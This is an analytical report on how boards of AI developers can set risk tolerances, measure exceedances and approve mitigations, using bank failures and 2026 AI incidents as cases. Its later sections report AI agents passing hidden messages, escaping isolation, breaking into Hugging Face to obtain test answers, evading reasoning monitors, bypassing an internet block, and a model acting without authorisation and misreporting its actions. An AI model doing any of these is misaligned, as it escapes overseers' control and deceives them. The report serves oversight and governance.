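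Bank directors may also hear less from their examiners. Since 2 November 2026, examiners can report lesser weaknesses as "observations" that management doesn't have to show the board, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026).

The OCC's complaint is a fair warning to AI boards, because part-time directors who track 200 limits will probably track none of them properly. The OCC still thinks the rules may be justified for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Frontier developers have more in common with those banks than with smaller banks, since most of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

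### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, made the trades. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs the events.

One of the unit's main limits used value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. At the 95% level the bank used, losses should exceed the estimate on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its $95 million limit, and its trades also pushed the whole bank over a separate $125 million limit for four days. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million.

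At the end of January the unit switched to a new model for calculating value at risk, and its measured risk fell by about half, although it hadn't sold the trades. It then made them much larger. In April JPMorgan told investors that the unit's average value at risk in the first quarter was $67 million, which was 29% below the unit's limit. In May it abandoned the new model and corrected the figure to $129 million, which was 36% above the limit.

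The unit that had exceeded the limit had also developed the new model and pressed for its quick approval. JPMorgan's own task force later found that one of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result.

The unit exceeded its various limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, but exceeding them didn't force anyone to stop. In February, one of the bank's risk measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The projection was almost exactly right, but staff in the unit dismissed it.

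### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a critical account of the bank's collapse and of its own supervision of the bank, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*.

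The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were rising, management changed the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. Long-lasting deposits are a good match for long-term bonds, so the change made the risk look smaller even though the bank had the same bonds and depositors as before.

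The Federal Reserve found little support for the new assumption. Many of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to go on, and customers usually move their money sooner when rates rise. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and they were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. The bank had also gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. According to the review, management hadn't given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and the board hadn't held management accountable for them.

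### Changing the measure

A company that has exceeded a risk limit can reduce the risk, raise the limit or change how it measures the risk, but only reducing the risk makes anyone safer. Directors will usually notice a higher limit because someone has to ask for it. They may not hear about a change in measurement, or may hear it described as a technical improvement.

A developer has even more ways than a bank to remove an exceedance without reducing the risk. Suppose its tolerance is 1 successful attack in 100, and attacks on its agent succeed in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%. Management proposes excluding attacks in which the user has several accounts, because ordinary customers have only one. That leaves 3 successes in 400 attempts, or 0.75%, which is within the tolerance. But the excluded attacks are the ones a criminal would use, and they succeeded 4.5% of the time.

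Measures do need to change sometimes. AI tests go out of date quickly, and a committee that never allowed a new one would soon be relying on tests that every model passes. JPMorgan could have had a good reason to replace its model too. The committee can allow improvements and still prevent this kind of disappearance with a few rules:

- Management reports results under the old and new measures together for at least two releases.
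- While a limit is exceeded under the old measure, it stays exceeded until the committee decides otherwise.
- The team whose product is over the limit can propose a new measure but can't approve it.
- Internal audit keeps a list of every change to a limit or measure, with the result just before and just after.

The first rule would have put both figures, $129 million and $67 million, in the same report. A director could then have asked why they differed so much without understanding either model.

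Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2025, although it did so publicly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger security for models above a certain level of danger. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as being at that level, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some kinds of malicious insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised this as a weakening of the requirements just before they took effect. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since a determined insider is very hard to stop. But a board should be suspicious when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it.

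### The thresholds developers have published

Most frontier developers have published a framework that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. These frameworks mainly use capability thresholds, which differ from risk tolerances. A capability threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, while a risk tolerance limits the danger that remains once those safeguards are in place. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without exceeding the developer's risk tolerance if the safeguards are good enough.

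OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is one of the few that include a number. A model can reach it by making it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months.

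A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Executives appoint the group's members and make the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee also has an approval right under the 2025 memorandum.

OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

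Anthropic has gone further in making its limits depend on competitors. In earlier versions of its policy, it pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and outside experts are to review the reports in some circumstances.

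The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may only hand the lead to a less careful one. That could well be true, but a model is just as dangerous to the public whether or not its developer is ahead. If a tolerance applies only to a company in the lead, executives can also adjust their estimate of how far ahead they are. Outside reviewers can criticise that estimate but can't order a pause. Anthropic's board could ask for an independent estimate of the company's lead before accepting it as a reason to continue.

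In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the board had more formal power over the wording of the limits than over decisions about whether a particular model was within them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which it considers a model dangerous. The company runs early warning tests, each with an alert level meant to be triggered before a model reaches the dangerous level, much like the buffer in a bank's limits. Internal councils review the company's response, and the framework doesn't assign any decision to the board of Alphabet, the parent company.

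| Framework | Are the levels numeric? | Who decides that a model has reached one? | What does the board do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A few, such as AI progress at five times the 2024 speed | Executives, advised by a staff group | Can review and reverse decisions |
| Anthropic (2025 version, before the rewrite) | A few, such as two years of AI progress in one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves changes to the policy |
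| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Mostly in words, with alert levels for individual tests | Internal councils | No decision assigned to Alphabet's board |
| EU Code of Practice | Levels must be measurable | The developer | Receives assessments of the company's risk management |

In all three companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been reached work for the business that would have to delay its product. Banks, at least formally, don't let traders decide whether they have exceeded their own limits. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be a risk officer whom the safety committee appoints and only the committee can overrule.

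### Risk acceptance under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

Signatories to the Code of Practice have to document and justify their criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial summary, describes measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's models haven't reached yet. The company also has to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. This should keep a developer from finding out just before a launch that it has no rule for its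 new model.

The company then has to apply the tiers with a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities that appear after a test, abilities the evaluators failed to elicit, and safeguards that somebody may get around. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of virology tasks. If better elicitation has raised past scores by up to 15 percentage points, it would be sensible for the company to treat 45% as the limit.

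A signatory may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it must take corrective action. The Code's options include restricting use and withdrawing the model.

The Code's approach is closer to banking practice than anything in the White House Accord, but the company still chooses the criteria, and the estimates behind them can be in words rather than numbers. A developer could set a generous tolerance, explain it at length and stay within it. Gomez and colleagues explain that the Code requires signatories to report the results of checks on their risk management to the board or an equivalent body. A committee that receives such a report can ask who chose the criteria and when they last changed.

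### Should tolerances be numbers?

Other dangerous industries set their risk tolerances as numbers. US nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure likely to destroy the plane should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company can argue for months about whether a risk is "low", but it can't easily deny that an estimate of 3% exceeds a limit of 1%.

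Numbers also let a company add risks together. If a developer has five products, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster, its total risk is about 1 in 200 per year. Describing each product's risk as "very low" would hide this total. The EU Code asks companies to judge their combined risk as well as each risk separately, which is hard to do in words alone.

The main objection to setting a risk tolerance is that nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI disaster. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for AI models helping someone build a weapon. Suppose a board wants the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack using its agent to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Its staff estimate that 100 serious attackers will try each year, that 1% of them will get past the agent's safeguards and get its help,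 and that 1 in 1,000 of those will cause that much damage. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the tolerance.

If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in a million to about one attack a year. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out, a reasonable range runs from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 19. The tolerance of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so the board doesn't know whether the company has exceeded it. A persuasive executive could bring the answer below the tolerance by choosing slightly lower estimates, without saying anything obviously false.

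In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also argue that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears most of it.

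A precise limit can also be a poor one. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set a tolerance of less than 1 answer in 20 to restricted questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. This is easy to check, but at that rate, if the answers were independent, someone who asked in 14 different ways would have about an even chance of getting one. The framework's limit on lying was also weak, since a model could lie in up to half of the cases on a test of honesty and still be accepted.

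Numerical tolerances work best for things a company can count, such as successful attacks, missed alarms and hours without monitoring. In the cyberattack example, Tern can directly test only one of the three estimates, the 1% of attackers who get past the safeguards, so the board should set its tolerance there. For a capability that has no good test, the board can use a written threshold and a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic used such a rule for Claude Opus 4. It applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this.

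### When a result counts as an exceedance

A tolerance of 1% is incomplete until the committee says whether it applies to the best estimate of the success rate or to the upper end of the range. If Tern gets one takeover in 300 attempts, the best estimate is 0.3%, but the upper end is 1.6%. Management will naturally quote the lower figure, which is within the tolerance, while a cautious director will quote the higher one and conclude that the tolerance has been exceeded.

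For a serious risk, the committee should use the upper end of the range. The developer then has to show that its product is safe enough, which it can often do by paying for more tests. The committee can still distinguish two cases that need different responses. If the whole range is above 1%, the product has exceeded the tolerance. If the range includes 1%, the tests haven't settled the question, and the committee treats the tolerance as exceeded until it has better evidence.

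A fictional developer's limits for its AI agent might look like this:

| Measure | Warning level | Tolerance | When staff check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that take over a network despite the safeguards (upper end of the range) | 0.5% | 1% | Before each release and after any major change |
| Safety alarms that staff review within 24 hours | 97% | 95% | Weekly |
| Internal agent activity that the monitoring system records | 99.5% | 99% | Daily |
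| Agents that reach an outside system without permission | One blocked attempt | One success | Continuously |

The warning levels give staff time to act, but they add to the cost of testing. Showing that the attack rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 attempts with no successful attack, twice as many as for 1%. The company may decide to accept more frequent warnings and spend the money for extra tests on a better safeguard.

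Banks report on their limits at least quarterly, which is much too slow for the last two rows. The EU Code has companies run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based on, for example, time, the computing power used in training, or how many people have access. Serious incidents and near misses are also reasons to reassess the risks. A developer could run the attack tests whenever it gives a model a new tool, because an agent that gains the ability to send email may become more dangerous.

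The developer's reporting protocol could then be fairly short. At a warning level, the team tells the risk officer within one working day. At the tolerance, the risk officer tells the committee's chair within 24 hours and sends every member a written account within three working days. If an agent has reached an outside system, the risk officer calls the chair at once. Nobody needs an executive's permission to make these reports. The risk officer sends the committee a monthly list of all warnings so that directors can see whether any keep recurring.

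Under a rule like this, OpenAI's staff would have had to report that agents crashed a server on 4 July 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Some of these reports will be false alarms. If the chair gets five calls in a month and all prove harmless, the committee can change the warning level at its next meeting, but it shouldn't let staff who are tired of calling change it themselves.

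A company that only uses AI may not need a separate set of limits. In November 2026 the OCC told its examiners that banks don't have to adopt a separate risk appetite for AI, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026). A bank can treat a faulty AI system as one more source of the fraud, security and lending risks it already manages. For a frontier developer, the model is the main source of danger, so directors would learn almost nothing about that danger from a general limit on "operational risk".

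## Approving mitigations when a tolerance is exceeded

Once the risk officer reports an exceedance, the safety committee has to decide how the company will respond. Management will often propose a repair and a launch date, and it is easiest for everyone to approve the repair and assume it works. A committee is less likely to do this if it agreed on a procedure before the bad result came in.

### From the first report to a closed case

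1. Confirm the exceedance. The evaluator and the committee's technical adviser check the logs for mistakes, such as a faulty test network. This should take a day or two, and the tolerance counts as exceeded in the meantime.
2. Contain the activity. Staff stop the test, training run or product feature that produced the result, or cut off its access to other systems. If the harm could spread, they do this before anyone has confirmed anything. They also save the logs and the exact model version.
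3. Hear management and the evaluator separately. Management explains the cause, its plan and the residual risk it expects. The evaluator then tells the committee, with no executives in the room, whether the plan deals with the cause.
4. Choose a response.
5. Set conditions. The committee names the person responsible and the deadline, limits what the company may do until then, and says which test result will count as success.
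6. Retest. Somebody who didn't build the mitigation repeats the test with new tasks as well as the old ones, because engineers can repair the exact cases an evaluator found and leave the underlying problem alone.
7. Close the case. Only the committee can do this, by a vote, after it has seen the retest. Internal audit checks a few months later that the mitigation is still running.

The first two steps should take no more than two days. The next three might take the committee a week, and the retest usually takes longer.

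Management could present its plan as a short safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such a case applies to "a given context", so an argument about an agent used by 500 trained customers doesn't cover the same agent with 5 million users.

### The possible responses

| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | It works even if nobody understands the cause yet | It is expensive, and it can also halt the research needed to find the cause |
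| Delay the release | Engineers get time for a repair and a retest before customers are exposed | Staff may already be using the model inside the company |
| Restrict access | Fewer people can cause or suffer harm, while trusted users still benefit | The failure rate per use stays the same, and criminals can steal accounts |
| Add safeguards | A good one protects everybody and may allow a full release | It may not work, or may block legitimate use |
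| Accept the risk for a limited time | Stopping can do harm too, for example if hospitals rely on the product for security | Temporary exceptions tend to become permanent |
| Change the tolerance | The old limit may have been a mistake | The exceedance disappears and nobody is safer |

The committee should usually combine these mitigations. If nobody can explain why the failures happened, the committee should stop or delay, because it would only be guessing which safeguard would work. Restricting access makes more sense when the cause is clear and the harm is small and reversible.

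Accepting a risk for a limited time is the response most open to abuse, so the decision should include an expiry date, an owner, interim limits and written reasons. The activity should stop on the expiry date unless management persuades the committee to renew the exception. If no date is set, the exception lasts until somebody objects, and objecting gets harder with each month that passes without an accident. The owner should be a single executive with the authority to carry out the repair, because members of a team may each assume that someone else is working on it.

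Interim limits cap the harm that can happen before the board's acceptance of a risk expires. Written reasons for accepting the risk let directors notice when an assumption has failed. If they accepted it because an agent had only 500 users, the acceptance should lapse when the agent has 5,000.

Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It isn't clear whether anyone had knowingly accepted this gap. If someone had, a 30-day expiry date on that decision would have brought the gap back for review in the summer of 2025, but only better monitoring would have helped if nobody knew about it.

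A change of tolerance needs a separate decision because it also applies to every later product, while the committee is deciding what to do about one. If directors decide both at the same meeting, with a launch waiting, they will probably set the new tolerance at whatever the current product can achieve. The full board should consider the change after the committee has closed the case under the old tolerance, and should take the same precautions as for a change in how the company measures a risk.

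### Archegos and Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a client, the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, collapsed. The bank had set risk limits, its staff had noticed the breaches and, by the end, someone was responsible for fixing them by a set date. The board appointed four directors to investigate with an outside law firm, and Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents their findings.

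Archegos made most of its bets through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos any gains on certain shares and Archegos owed the bank any losses. Clients deposit collateral, called margin, in case they can't pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for a lower margin rate, and the bank cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The bank kept the right to demand more on three days' notice.

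One of the bank's limits applied to its potential exposure, an estimate of what it could lose if Archegos failed. Another applied to its loss in a hypothetical market crash.

| Date | Exceedance | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than 10 times the $20 million limit | The business side said it was comfortable with the margin |
| July 2020 | A crash loss of $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Staff discussed a new margin system, but the talks trailed off |
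| September 2020 | A loss of nearly twice the limit, even in a milder scenario that the business side had requested | A committee of executives discussed Archegos and set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | Still over both limits | The risk department raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Archegos's swaps were four times as large as the next client's | The committee ordered a new margin system "within the next couple of weeks" |

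The March decision set out an owner, a target date in April and a fallback, but the choice of owner and the fallback were both weak. The owner, who headed the risk unit inside the business, had spent years selling the bank's services to Archegos. The fallback was to ask Archegos for another $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. The new margin system would have required about $1.3 billion at once, so the fallback was less than a fifth of what the bank thought it needed.

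The bigger mistake was not restricting Archegos in the meantime. Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral at Archegos's request, and from 12 March it let Archegos add $1.48 billion of new bets. Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The bank may have had to return that collateral, but it could have demanded more on three days' notice and refused the new bets.

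The business side mainly feared losing the client. When the risk department suggested asking for $1 billion, the reply was that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." Executives at an AI developer will likewise worry that customers might leave during a delay.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone at the committee's meetings had warned more senior executives or the board. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March. Afterwards, Credit Suisse set strict time limits for correcting exceedances. It also removed nine executives and took back about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported.

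Credit Suisse's board commissioned the investigation into the bank's dealings with Archegos, and the resulting report harshly criticizes executives. But according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, the report does not mention a US rule requiring the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on the unit's risks.

### Twelve harmful runs in 400

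Suppose the fictional nonprofit Tern tests how often an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files. The developer's tolerance is 1% of runs. Tern finds harmful actions in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%.

The committee's adviser first checks whether the failure rate really exceeds the tolerance. With 12 failures, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 4.8%, so the whole range is above the tolerance. Management argues that 3 of the 12 actions were harmless, but even without those 3, the lower end of the range is still 1.2%. Meanwhile, the head of security revokes the agent's permission to delete files on the computers of employees already using it.

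Management tells the committee that the agent does damage when it tries to work around an error, and proposes extra training and a safeguard that asks the user before any deletion. Tern then meets the directors without management and points out that in 4 of the 12 cases the agent sent data to the wrong place and deleted nothing. Even a perfect safeguard against deletions would therefore leave 4 failures in 400, which is exactly 1%. The committee tells management to cover outgoing data too.

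After the repair, Tern tries 400 new runs and finds 2 harmful actions. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.6%, so the retest doesn't show that the agent complies, even though an executive can truthfully say that the observed rate is 0.5%, half the tolerance. With 2 harmful actions, Tern would need about 630 runs to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

Management suggests adding 230 runs to reach that number. The agent would then pass only if none of the new runs failed. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has just a 32% chance of doing so, and management would probably ask for more runs after a failure. A developer that keeps adding runs and checking the total can eventually stop at a lucky moment. It is better to fix the size of a new test in advance. In 2,000 fresh runs, up to 12 failures would show compliance. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test about 79% of the time, and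 one at 1% would pass less than 5% of the time. (All of this assumes independent runs.)

The developer expects customers to start 200,000 runs a day after a full launch. The committee's options look quite different at that scale:

| Option | Harmful actions per day if the rate is 0.5% | If the rate is 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch fully now | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Launch to 500 customers, with at most 2,000 runs a day | 10 | 32 |
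| Wait a month for the larger test | 0 among customers | 0 among customers |
| Raise the tolerance to 2% and launch | 1,000 | 3,200 |

If the committee changed the tolerance to 2%, the agent would meet it immediately and do just as much damage as before. The committee could also ask for another safeguard, but nobody yet knows whether the agent needs one.

Waiting is the safest option. The argument for a small launch is that real customers will use the agent in ways Tern didn't think of, and the company can limit the damage while it learns. One director objects that customers shouldn't be test subjects. The others agree to tell customers about the results and let them decide, and the committee passes this resolution:

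> The agent took 12 harmful actions in 400 runs, exceeding the tolerance of 1%. The retest of version 2.3 (2 in 400) does not show compliance, so the exceedance remains open. The Company may offer version 2.3 to at most 500 business customers, for at most 2,000 runs a day in total, until 30 June unless the Committee votes to renew this permission. The agent works only on files that have a backup, and it asks the user before it deletes anything or sends data outside the customer's systems. The Company gives every customer the test results before the customer's first use. The Chief Product Officer is responsible for these limits. The Risk Officer reports all known harmful actions to the Committee every Friday, and suspends the agent at once after more than 140 in a week (1% of 14,000 runs) or after any that the customer cannot reverse. Tern tests version 2.3 on 2,000 new runs by 15 June, and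 up to 12 harmful runs will show compliance. Nobody may add runs or change the scoring after the test begins. The Committee accepts this risk because the limits keep the possible harm small and reversible, and because customers will have agreed to it. If either reason stops being true, the permission ends. The tolerance stays at 1%, and the Board will consider any proposal to change it at a separate meeting after this case closes. Two directors voted in favor, and one voted against because they would have waited for the larger test.

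### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several decisions of this kind that the company made in the summer of 2026, before it understood what was wrong. In May, AI agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other and from the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and some internet access late that month.

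Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool flagged the activity on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory until it failed. The security team blocked one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. The leaders who handled the failure didn't know about the message board.

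By 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent breaks into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. They later moved back into OpenAI's own network, where an alert on 19 July finally led staff to begin stopping the runs.

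OpenAI repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests without finding out why agents were using it so heavily. A rule against restarting tests until someone had explained the cause might have led the security team to the colleagues who had seen the message board in May.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

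On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the board's Safety and Security Committee (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI hasn't explained what this oversight involved. The company also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their analysis therefore didn't cover the decision on 27 June or the response to the failure on 4 July, which are probably the two things a board would most want an outsider to examine.

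### Decisions after the incident

OpenAI and Anthropic made several major decisions over the next three months, and their announcements reveal very little about their boards.

| Decision | Who announced or explained it | What the board is known to have done | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, then restarts its largest run | The company and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Its committee oversaw the review of the incident | Who approved the restart, and what results they required |
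| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with restrictions | The company | Nothing specific, though its committee has a right of approval | Whether the committee voted, and whether it heard from outside testers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Nothing | Who made the final decision, and how far the model missed the standard |
| OpenAI pauses again in September and resumes in October | The company | Nothing | Who approved the restart |
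| Anthropic pauses evaluations and training environments | The company | Nothing | Whether its board or safety committee knew at the time |

A company announcement can leave out a board that was closely involved, so the gaps in this table don't show that directors did nothing.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said the pause followed from the company's commitment to step in when models improve faster than its ability to keep them safe.

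The pause was expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Restarting in stages is good practice. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the kinds of safeguards OpenAI added, including stronger isolation and monitoring, but doesn't give a pass mark or mention an outside check, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the requirements were.

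### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI handled the first warning about Astra well. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, without waiting for a firm result. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

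OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. Monitors check what the model does for other users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users may have to review actions flagged in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, and the task stops if an action is flagged while the model is running through another company's software.

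OpenAI published some evidence for these mitigations. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Other filters should catch some of the 8.5% of attempts that got past Astra itself, but OpenAI's announcement includes no tolerance to compare that figure with.

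*Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day of the release, discloses a weakness in one of the mitigations, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI says that it saw evasion mainly when it asked the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol does. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but it also means that the company is relying more on the model's good behavior and less on catching bad behavior.

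A board would also have had good reason to hear from outside testers. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings could be correct, since the tests were different, but a director who heard only OpenAI's would have a much more favourable view of Astra than one who heard both.

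OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it to Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it needed to because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but their wording also affects how much judgement executives can use. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed a release only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or below. The current version's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives executives more room. A board should approve such changes separately from any release that depends on them.

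### The shelved model and the September pause

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and misreported its actions. Mint also reports that the model had improved in other ways, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence on hard tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions.

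OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra 6.1 because the model missed the company's standard. Of OpenAI's decisions that autumn, this one looks most like a tolerance working as intended. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. An independent board committee would answer only part of that objection, because its members would still be directors of the same company.

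A separate incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run. An agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It isn't clear whether this alert was in that category. If it was, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

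OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes by late October. A committee following the procedure above would keep that part of the case open.

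### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic paused work after its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) describes the company as the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

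Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed under a new monitor. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved version of the monitor. This is a useful example for a committee because Anthropic required each environment to meet a condition before it resumed, instead of setting one restart date for everything.

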